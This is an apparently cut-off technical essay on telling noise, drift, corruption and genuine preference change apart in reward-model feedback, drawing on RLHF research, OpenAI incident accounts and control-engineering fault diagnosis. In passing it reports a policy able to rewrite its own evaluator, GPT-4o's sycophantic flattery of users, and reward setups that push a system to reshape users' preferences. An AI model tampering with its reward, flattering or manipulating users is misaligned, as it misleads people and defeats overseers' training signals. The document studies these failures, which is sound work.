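# Detecting Drifting or Corrupted Feedback Sources in Reward Modeling

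## Where feedback enters post-training and how it can go wrong

Reward modeling trains language models on judgments of quality that nobody can write down as a formula. A developer collects judgments of a model's outputs, fits a second model to predict those judgments, and trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This is part of post-training, which turns a model that can only continue text into an assistant that answers questions. The feedback sources are human annotators, AI judges (language models prompted to score or compare outputs), reward models, and streams of user ratings. Any of these can become unreliable during training, and the training run will usually continue anyway.

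### From a prompt to a trained policy

The classic procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they optimise the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model's scores.

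Preference data start with a prompt and two answers. In an example from *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and says which wavelengths scatter more, while the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator, human or AI, picks the first, and the pair goes into the dataset with that answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert's book chapter *Preference Data* points out that this label can be valid even if both answers are wrong, since it records only which one was better.

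Human comparisons tend to arrive in batches. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The answers being compared should come from the model in training or a close relative, because different models write differently and labels on one model's prose transfer imperfectly to another's. The answers that annotators judge therefore change whenever the model does.

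The developer then trains the policy in a loop. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After a while, the developer sends new outputs to the annotators and repeats the process. Meta collected data in 14 such stages for Llama 2.

### One comparison, worked through

The usual reward model rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a score *r*. The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is then the logistic function of the difference:

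$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.8 and the vague one 0.6. The gap, or reward margin, is 1.2, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.77 that the annotator picks the Rayleigh answer. Training minimises a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled choice. If the label correctly favours the Rayleigh answer, the loss is 0.26 and training widens the gap a little. If someone has recorded the label the wrong way round, the loss is 1.46 and training narrows the gap. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.23 for the correct label and 0.77 for the reversed one. The reversed label's gradient is therefore more than three times as large, and this ratio grows as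 the model becomes more confident in the right answer.

Random label flips do less damage over many labels. If annotators would really choose the Rayleigh answer 77 percent of the time, and one label in five then flips at random, that answer will win 66 percent of the recorded comparisons and the reward model will learn a gap of about 0.67. This gap is smaller than it would be without the flips, but the Rayleigh answer still scores higher, and would continue to do so as long as fewer than half the labels were flipped.

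The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a higher average score from a newly fitted reward model is not by itself evidence that anything has improved or gone wrong.

### What developers use now

Few developers still run this procedure in its pure form. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, they reward correctness directly, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Where it cannot, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names pairwise preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a judge checks one by one. For medical questions, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, calculate the reward as the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric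 has criteria worth 5 and 3 points and a penalty of 4, an answer that earns both and avoids the penalty scores 1. If the judge wrongly sees the penalised behaviour in that answer, the score falls to 0.5.

Pipelines combine these elements in different ways. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses verifiable rewards first, then RLHF in a separate stage for instruction-following and overall interaction quality. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that write an evaluation. It describes rules as precise but narrow, and conventional reward models as stable but open to exploitation through superficial patterns. Generative ones are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more. The pipeline also uses answers written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on machine-written text leads to verbose,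 formulaic output. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the scalar reward model and has the policy itself judge answers against rubrics. The company reports needing only a minimal set of human annotations.

Human judgment often reaches a model indirectly, through datasets or reward models that other people built, and sometimes the same judgments reach several models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains its generative reward model on HelpSteer3 (a public set of human annotations), votes by users of the Arena comparison site, and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this mixture for another model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new human labels. Its "RLHF" takes prompts from an older preference dataset, leaves the human labels out of training, and uses a downloaded reward model for all scoring. A systematic error in a popular dataset or reward model would pass to everyone who builds on it,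 and few of them employ the annotators they would need to ask about it.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Noise, drift, corruption and new material

*Random noise* is error without a pattern. For example, an annotator shown two nearly identical answers may pick one more or less by chance. The worked pair suggests that training should tolerate a lot of random noise, and experiments mostly support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested the model on clean data. Accuracy on RewardBench was 0.80 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.76 with half, and 0.53, close to guessing, with all of them.

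Policies can be similarly robust. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty automatic checks, bases its theory on a quantity J, which is one minus the rate of false passes minus the rate of false failures. Learning should only slow down while J is positive, drift without improving when J is zero, and collapse when J is negative. In one experiment the review covers, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed, compared with 76 percent when trained on clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size, collapsed at 30 percent reversals, where J is 0.4, still well above zero.

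*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view, reporting no safe noise threshold and measurable losses at 20 to 30 percent noise. The two positions are closer than the title suggests, because a four-point loss on a mathematics test can count as robustness or damage, depending on expectations. The collapse of the Llama model is harder to reconcile with the theory, and is a reason not to assume that a noise tolerance measured on one model holds for another.

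*Drift* is a change over time in how a source judges the same material. In week one, an annotator might mark down any medical answer that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor. By week five, after hundreds of such answers, the annotator no longer does. Each label looks sensible on its own, and the labels within either week are consistent with one another. An AI judge can drift overnight if the provider replaces the model without changing its name.

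*Corruption* means that wrong labels or scores enter the pipeline through error, a bug or tampering. For example, a script that imports one vendor's file might swap the "chosen" and "rejected" columns, so the dataset records the reverse of the annotators' correct judgments. Where the bad labels fall matters more than their share of the dataset. If a fifth of all labels flip at random, the reward model still learns the right ranking for every kind of prompt. If the flipped fifth is instead every medical comparison, the reward model will learn to prefer the worse medical answer, and its average accuracy will still look respectable. The policy can also tamper with its own feedback. *Controllable AI* (2026) cites a coding task, scored by running the program, in which the model being trained could rewrite the evaluator.

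The last kind of failure can occur even when the feedback source hasn't changed. For example, a reward model might be trained on answers of about 200 words, among which the longer ones were usually more complete. Months later, the policy writes 2,000-word answers, which are outside the range the reward model was fitted to, but the model still scores longer answers higher. It would still give the old answers exactly the same scores, whereas an annotator who had drifted would not.

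This happens to some degree in every RLHF run, because developers fit the reward model to the starting model's outputs and then use it on a policy that moves steadily away from that starting point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the resulting estimate is statistically inconsistent, meaning that more comparisons of the original kind would not bring it to the right value for the new outputs. It proposes refitting the reward model periodically, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current outputs. Reward models can also fail on new outputs that look familiar. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) documents cases where rewording an answer without changing its meaning reverses the reward model's preference.

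### How an error travels

OpenAI has published two accounts of feedback going wrong in its own products. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a minor error. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin".

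As goblin mentions rose under the Nerdy prompt, they also rose at nearly the same relative rate without it, although the reward applied only with the prompt. Outputs from these training runs then went into the fine-tuning data, and the next model learned from them. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. By then, removing the faulty reward was not enough, and OpenAI also had to filter the training data. A slight preference for confident wording over accurate wording could spread the same way, and it would be harder to find than goblin mentions because there would be no specific word to search for.

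The earlier case, in April 2025, did more harm. An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Nothing in the account suggests that users had begun to rate differently. OpenAI had changed how much their ratings counted, which shifted the combined reward even though, as far as one can tell, no individual feedback source had changed.

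Before launch, the update did well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, though the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the evaluation and trial results, and began to withdraw it within days.

### No true value to compare with

Post-training has no fully reliable reference for checking a feedback source, except where a program can check the answer, and even then someone has to have written the right test. Plesner and colleagues put an oracle that always returns the true verdict at the top of their hierarchy of graders, but they call it unattainable; human annotators and language models only approximate it. Experimenters therefore use a substitute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a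 "gold-standard judge", itself a model, supplies the labels that are treated as truth. Plesner and colleagues used three frontier models from different companies and averaged the results. Two human experts reviewed 50 of one model's verdicts and found no errors, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. The team also warns that the three models may share biases.

A grader's agreement with such a reference only loosely predicts how well a policy trained on its verdicts will perform. On the hard medical questions, two graders each had an F1 score (a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.76 against the references. A policy trained on the verdicts of the first, Gemma 4 26B, was among the best in the experiment. The second, Qwen3 8B, graded a policy that had started as a copy of Qwen3 8B, and that policy ended up worse than with no training. Measuring agreement did identify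 very poor graders. But the team measured it on a fixed set of answers, and a one-time check cannot cover the new answers a policy produces as it trains.

*Controllable AI* describes a learned reward as an imperfect sensor that can go stale or be exploited, and observes that nothing in the training objective closes the gap between what the reward measures and what people want. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from a trusted earlier model. This limits how far a bad reward can shift the policy but does not correct the reward itself.

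A developer does have a record of labels over time. Suppose that between two weekly batches, the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer the longer answer falls from 60 percent to 45. The vendor may have hired new staff, or an import script may have swapped the columns in one file. The policy may have started padding its answers, so that the longer one is now worse. Or people may have grown tired of long answers, in which case the labels are right and the training target should follow them. The developer can't tell from the drop alone which of these happened.

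## Telling a fault from a change of preference

A change in labels is easy to judge when the labels have right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looks at crowd workers who each labelled 200 small photographs with known contents. The accuracy of 18 of the 2,571 workers fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. Those drops are clearly faults rather than changes of preference. When annotators stop preferring the longer of two answers, there is no answer key, so the shift could be a fault or a change that the training target should follow.

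The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. This advice is sensible when annotators are tired, but if people's preferences have really changed, the errors are now in the old labels.

### What a changed label can mean

*Noise* would average out if a source judged the same pair many times while its preferences stayed the same. The hard case is an annotator who sees good reasons for both a blunt answer and a gentle one, and whose mood decides which reasons come to mind. If that annotator picks the blunt answer three times out of four, this is a weak preference rather than a mistake, and the Bradley-Terry formula represents it quite well.

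A feedback source has a *bias* when its judgments are systematically influenced by something it should not reward. Whether an influence counts as a bias therefore depends on what the developer wants the source to report. For example, an annotator may favour bulleted answers because they are quicker to check. This is a bias if the eventual readers want flowing prose, but not if they also skim and so prefer bullets.

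*Legitimate disagreement* exists when people who understand the task and pay attention still choose differently because they give different weight to real considerations. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) proposes recognising it by comparing each pair of answers against 21 principles, one at a time. If some principles favour one answer and none favours the other, the paper calls a choice of the other answer arbitrary. If the principles conflict, the annotator has discretion. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "See a doctor" follows the principle of referring people to experts. If no principle favours either answer, the principles give no basis for choosing.

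In two public safety datasets, the 21 principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Where they agreed, human labels went against them in 28.9 percent of cases in one dataset and 14.4 percent in the other. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgment of which response each principle favoured. GPT-4o's choices went against the principles less than 1 percent of the time, as expected when the same model interprets them. Some of the "arbitrary" human choices may reflect a better reading of a principle than GPT-4o's, or a good reason that was not among the 21.

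Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a harder case for this definition, in which one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The two may agree about the answers and differ only on what a word in the instructions means. Asking them again won't expose the problem, because each applies the same reading every time.

*Absence of preference* means that a person has no view but gives a label because the form requires one. The hard case is a person who would press an "undecided" button if there were one. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that such a button pools indifference, where the answers seem equally good, with incomparability, where the person cannot weigh their different merits against each other. Slightly improving one answer can sometimes distinguish the two. An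 indifferent person should then prefer the improved answer, while someone who finds the answers incomparable may still be undecided.

*Preference change* is a change in what people want that the training target should follow. Suppose a regulator withdraws a painkiller and annotators stop preferring answers that recommend it. They still want safe pain relief, and only their beliefs about the drug have changed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) doubt that such a change of belief should count as a change in what a person values. This hardly matters for training, because the model should stop recommending the drug either way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues have similar doubts about a person who turns down breakfast having just eaten it, but in that case the training target should not change.

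An *influenced preference* is one that the system itself has changed. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. By this definition, a tutor that gives a pupil a taste for algebra and a chatbot that makes its users depend on flattery both influence preferences. The definition does not settle which kinds of influence are acceptable.

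### One equation, two explanations

These definitions are hard to apply because labels do not record their causes. The difficulty is easier to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a choice are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the source picks the first answer to the chance that it picks the second. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds equal the first answer's score minus the second's.

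Suppose a source's log-odds of picking the first answer are 2 on one pair and −1 on another. It then picks the first answer 88 percent of the time on the first pair and 27 percent on the second. A month later the log-odds are 1 and −0.5, which correspond to 73 and 38 percent. Both log-odds have moved halfway to zero, where the choice would be a coin toss, and neither has changed sign. The natural conclusion is that the source has become noisier.

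Now suppose the later log-odds are 1 and +0.5, so the source picks the first answer in the second pair 62 percent of the time. Mixing in random choices cannot explain this, because it pulls log-odds towards zero but never past it, so the source's preference between the two answers has reversed.

The lengths of the answers suggest why. In the first pair, the first answer is 100 words shorter than the second, and in the second pair it is 150 words longer. Let Δ be the old score gap, *d* the difference in length in hundreds of words, and *b* the weight that the source now gives to length:

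$$\text{log-odds} = \Delta + b\,d$$

With *b* equal to 1, the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the first pair and −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 for the second, as observed. But *b* could be a new bias towards long answers, in which case the target is still Δ and the developer should subtract the length term. It could also be a new preference for long answers, in which case the target has become Δ + *bd* and the term should stay. Because the equation is the same in both cases, more labels would give a more precise estimate of *b* but wouldn't show whether to subtract the term.

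*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the person pays to it. It proves a more general result: for any true values and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the observed choices exactly. A steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats also fits the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that people would endorse that preference on reflection.

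Under Xing's model, the "noisier" verdict in the first example is also open to doubt. Halved log-odds could mean that annotators are half as attentive, or that the answers have become closer in value to them. Votes on a hard-to-judge pair will split roughly evenly whether the answers are about equally good or one contains a serious error that few people notice.

Labels can provide evidence about whether a single score lies behind all the choices. If one does, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes from the Arena comparison site and found that 4.2 percent of the variation was cyclical in a way no single score could produce, against 2.5 percent expected from chance. This is evidence against a single score, but it doesn't reveal a fault, since pooling people with different but steady preferences can also produce cycles.

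Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not tell a fault from a change of preference, for reasons Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a set of wants and a "planner", which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour fits someone who wants to do exactly what they do and does it competently, someone who wants nothing and acts by reflex, or someone who wants the opposite and reliably chooses the worst option. Under reasonable measures of simplicity, these absurd accounts are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour, and simpler than the sensible account, in which the person has ordinary human wants and biases.

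Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation cannot supply them. But people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. In a labelling project, the assumption may be as modest as "extra words are worth nothing in themselves". A developer who adopts this assumption has decided, rather than discovered, that *b* is a bias.

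Experiments can narrow the range of explanations. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who learns by trial and error which option works best. If an option succeeds 40 percent of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes, it will seem to succeed 70 percent of the time. The user will then behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 70 percent of the time, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two.

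An observer may do better by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will eventually give it up, while a user who already believes in the option and has strong confirmation bias will explain the failures away and keep choosing it. The test works because confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. It can miss a distortion that is fixed. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure correctly will react to a run of failures as an unbiased user would.

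A developer can test why annotators choose longer answers by padding an answer with repetition and asking them to compare it with the original. If they prefer the padded version, length itself attracts them. If they do not, they were probably choosing longer answers for the extra content. This helps distinguish a fault from a change of preference, although someone could still argue that liking padding is a legitimate preference.

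### Asking the same person again

Repeating a question is the most direct way to look for noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, past crimes, and years of life that a transplant would add. Each session had 60 pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognise them.

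The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions, spaced about two days apart on average. Participants reversed their usual choice about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Careless clicking alone would not produce the pattern of reversals. They were rarest when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and more common when the features favoured different patients. Participants who took more features into account also reversed themselves more.

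Keswani and colleagues call these reversals *response instability*, and distinguish them from *model instability*, a change in the rule that seems to lie behind a person's choices. To measure model instability, they fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how much that person's models agreed on 10,000 new pairs, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

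A person who answers repeated pairs inconsistently while their fitted model stays stable is noisy, and one who answers consistently while the model changes may have changed their mind. But the two measures usually agreed. When the team split participants at the median of each measure, 147 were stable on both and 153 were unstable on both. Only 55 had unstable responses with a stable model, and 49 had the reverse. The method probably causes some of this overlap, because a model with eight weights fitted to 60 inconsistent choices will vary even if the person's priorities are fixed.

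The clearest trend, and the hardest to interpret, is that people with stable responses came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have become tired and fallen back on whatever mattered most to them, or they may have worked out what they really thought. Training should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. Keswani and colleagues say that the choices alone cannot show which happened.

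The instability made people's choices harder to predict. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. The participants were lay people judging imaginary patients over two weeks at most, so the study is better evidence about short-term wavering than about how moral views change over years.

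### Labels without a preference behind them

In a paper subtitled "RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences", Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before they decide how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that people's answers on some political issues hardly predicted their later answers.

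In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, researchers found 44 cases where the same person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange of "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no attitude, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to errors such as misreading, and only one to a genuine but unsettled preference.

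The team selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't mean that most labels reflect no attitude. The classification also depends heavily on the content being rated. The team attributes inconsistent ratings of a greeting to people having no attitude toward it, because a greeting gives them so little to judge. It explains inconsistent ratings of a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model by competing ways of judging the answer. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on the team's interpretation of the content, not on the ratings alone.

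One objection is that statistical models of noise could account for the inconsistency if they had separate parameters for each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different problems need different remedies: a developer should exclude a rating that carries no information, but ask a better question if the rating depends on the wording. They add that the inconsistency leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

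That last result can also support the opposite conclusion. People who rate most prompts close to 100 have little room to vary, so the scale may account for some of the link between consistency and severity. If some permissive annotators hold a real minority view, the filter also removes that view along with the noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with content and wording. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

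Averaging over many labels does not remove the errors in labels that follow wording or length. It works better for empty labels, since reward models tolerate many random labels. I expect most developers to object that averaging already works well enough, and Ghafouri and colleagues concede that the wider prevalence of the problem is unknown and that nobody has yet shown that filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

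### Evidence from outside the labels

Frequent reversals on repeated items suggest noise or the lack of a preference. If a shift persists when annotators see the items again, noise is unlikely to explain it, but bias, influence or a real change of preference could.

An annotator's stated reasons can help to tell a fault from a change of preference. An annotator who writes that the longer answer covers drug interactions has responded to its content, while one who writes that it "looks thorough" may not have read it closely. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting such reasons. But people can be wrong about why they chose something, and will sometimes even defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness. A developer can check a stated reason with new pairs of answers. If drug interactions are what matter to the annotator, they should prefer a short answer that covers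 them to a long one that leaves them out.

A developer can also show annotators their old and new choices side by side, supply the relevant facts, and ask which choices they stand by. If they reject the new ones, that is good evidence of a fault. Endorsement is weaker evidence of a real change of preference, because a person under the influence of a system may sincerely endorse its effects. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone can become the fully informed, impartial and calm judge of philosophical ideal.

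A changed guideline is a strong explanation for a shift in feedback when the dates match and the shift appears only in the items the guideline covers. If a developer tells annotators on 1 March to stop rewarding disclaimers, and they stop that day, they are following the instruction. But their compliance doesn't show that the new guideline reflects what users want. New guidelines also often come with new training or a new interface, and a fault in either would begin on the same day.

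If the same shift appears among unconnected people, such as annotators at two vendors and users who have never seen the guidelines, one team's fatigue or one faulty import script is an unlikely cause. The engineering methods in the next section are based on comparing several sources. Still, unconnected people can share a bias, especially if they have all grown used to the same chatbot. A shift in only one group is not proof of a fault either, because a real change of view may start with a small group.

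### When the system has changed the people

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem of influence with an imaginary user called Bob, who at first values seeing conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. If the system shows him conspiracy theories anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values seeing them at +100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30, while showing him conspiracy theories each time earns 100 (−100, then 100 twice). A system that maximises total approval, as Bob gives it at each step, will therefore convert him.

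In the second example, Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Mathematically, her case has the same states, actions and values as Bob's. Yet many people would side with Bob as he was before the system intervened, and with Diana as she was afterwards. No rule based only on the values can produce both judgments. This is the length problem again, but here the system being trained may have caused the shift.

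Carroll and colleagues show that ignoring any preferences people form later has its own danger, which they call *reward lock-in*. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie approves of at the start, when Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will go on encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting new labels may not help, because by then the chatbot may have kept Charlie's preferences from changing.

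"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible training targets, including people's initial preferences, their preferences at each moment, their final preferences, and the preferences they would have had without the system. All eight either risk rewarding influence that people would not want or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable action. Ordinary RLHF comes closest to using final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

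Carroll and colleagues built these examples to show which incentives can arise, but the examples cannot show how often deployed models change what people want. To measure that, researchers would need to know what the same people would have preferred without the system. They could compare users with people who have never used it, but the two groups are likely to differ in other ways too.

### Training on preferences that move

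Some training methods assume that the newest labels are right. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, note that when preferences change, ordinary training treats the change as label noise and gives old and new labels the same weight. Their method multiplies a label's weight by a constant factor for each step of its age. With a factor of 0.9, a label ten steps older than another counts about a third as much.

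Son and colleagues' method outperformed standard training when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. But they simulated the drift, for example by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data, so the newer labels were guaranteed to be correct. If the latest import had swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" columns, the method would give the reversed labels the most weight because they were the newest.

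Later work mostly keeps this assumption. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a user's preferences can switch, an agent that never uses feedback after acting will keep making mistakes throughout the interaction. If the agent instead updates after its first error following each switch, its total mistakes are roughly proportional to the number of switches. The proof assumes that the feedback correctly identifies what the user now wants. *PREFER* (2026), a method for writing personalised summaries of reviews, follows a simulated user whose interest moves gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Its estimates catch up after a lag, and during such a lag a correct new label conflicts with the model's estimates, as an error would.

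*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that people's scoring standards shift during a session. It trains agents on people's real-time scores, but compares scores only within windows of ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds, and treats very small differences as no preference. This should remove slow drift in how generously people score. But none of these methods tests whether the drift is the kind it assumes.

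### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose annotators near the end of a contract start to rush and pick whichever answer is longer. If the developer mistakes this for a new preference and gives recent labels more weight, the policy will learn to write longer answers. Correcting the labels later may not be enough, because the padding may already have spread into the next model's training data, as mentions of goblins did at OpenAI.

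The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real change of preference as a fault, and small groups are especially vulnerable to it. Suppose one annotator in ten is autistic, and some pairs of answers differ only in whether they use "person with autism" or "autistic person". At first, 70 percent of choices favour "person with autism", among autistic and other annotators alike. Over the following year, the autistic annotators change their minds, and their share drops to 20 percent. The other annotators' choices stay the same, so the overall share falls only from 70 to 65 percent, which could easily pass for noise.

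The change is much more visible in the quality checks on individual annotators, where it looks like a fault. The autistic annotators' rate of agreement with the majority on these pairs has fallen from 70 percent to 20 percent. If the vendor removes them for poor agreement, the overall share returns to 70 percent and the agreement statistics improve. The reward model then favours a wording that most of the people it describes have rejected. Later batches will not correct this, because the annotators who would object have been removed.

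Keeping their labels would preserve the evidence but not change the outcome. With everyone's choices pooled, "person with autism" is still preferred 65 to 35, and the reward model still scores it higher, by 0.62 instead of 0.85. To act on the change, the developer would have to look at the group separately and decide that its view on this question should count for more than its share of the annotators. That is a normative assumption that people may reasonably dispute. In the meantime, the developer can set suspect labels aside with their dates and sources instead of deleting them, so that a wrong verdict can be reversed.

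## How control engineering finds a faulty sensor

When a temperature reading climbs, a plant operator has much the same problem as a developer whose labels have shifted. The tank may be getting hotter or the thermometer may be failing, and the operator cannot tell which from one thermometer. Control engineers therefore measure the same thing in more than one way and compare the results. They have worked out how many measurements it takes to distinguish a real change from a faulty sensor.

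*Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems* (Sheikhi, Gleizer et al., 2026), a survey of the field, divides the work into four tasks. *Detection* finds that something has gone wrong, and *isolation* identifies the component responsible. *Estimation* measures how large the fault is and how it develops. *Mitigation*, often called recovery, limits the damage, for example by disconnecting the faulty sensor and relying on the others. In a labelling project, these tasks would mean noticing that the labels have become inconsistent, tracing the problem to one vendor, measuring how strongly that vendor's annotators now favour long answers, and setting their labels aside. Mitigation depends on isolation, because disconnecting a healthy sensor by mistake leaves the system relying on the faulty one.

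*A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part I* (Venkatasubramanian, Rengaswamy and colleagues, 2003) lists the common ways for an instrument to fail: it may stick at a fixed value, acquire a constant bias, or give readings outside its possible range. An out-of-range reading, like a score of 12 on a ten-point scale, is easy to catch without a second instrument. A bias is harder to catch because every biased reading may look plausible.

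### Duplicate sensors and predicted readings

The simplest way to find a faulty sensor is to install several of the same kind, which engineers call hardware redundancy. In *Control System Failure Monitoring Using Generalized Parity Relations*, a NASA-supported MIT thesis, Van Schalkwyk (1991) describes the usual arrangement, in which three or more sensors measure the same variable and a vote identifies the one that disagrees. This works for any type of discrepancy, and engineers don't have to list the possible failures in advance. But the extra sensors add cost and weight, and the large, flexible space structures Van Schalkwyk studied might have about 200 sensors and other control components, too many to triplicate. Labelling has a similar problem, because having three annotators judge every comparison triples the cost.

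The alternative is *analytical redundancy*, in which a model predicts what a sensor should read. Van Schalkwyk's example is a vehicle of mass *m* and speed *v*, pushed by a known force *f*. After a short time Δt, the speed should have risen by *f*Δt/*m*, so an engineer can check the speed sensor by calculating

$$r = v(t+\Delta t) - v(t) - \frac{f\,\Delta t}{m}$$

If the vehicle has a mass of 1,000 kg, a force of 2,000 newtons should raise its speed from 10 to 12 metres per second in one second. If the sensor reads 11, then *r* is −1, and any of three faults could be the cause. The sensor may be reading too low, the engine may be delivering only half the force that the controller requested, or the model may be wrong because someone has loaded another 1,000 kg onto the vehicle.

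A reward model can serve the same purpose as the vehicle equation. Suppose it predicts that annotators will choose the more detailed answer in 77 percent of 1,000 new comparisons, but they choose it in 65 percent. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three points, so the annotators may have changed. But the policy may also have started writing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, which corresponds to the extra load. The check needs no additional labels, but it is only as reliable as the model's predictions for the new answers.

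Nuclear plants use both approaches. *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes methods that check a sensor against a value predicted from other plant readings, and methods that average the readings of redundant sensors and check them for consistency.

### Residuals and thresholds

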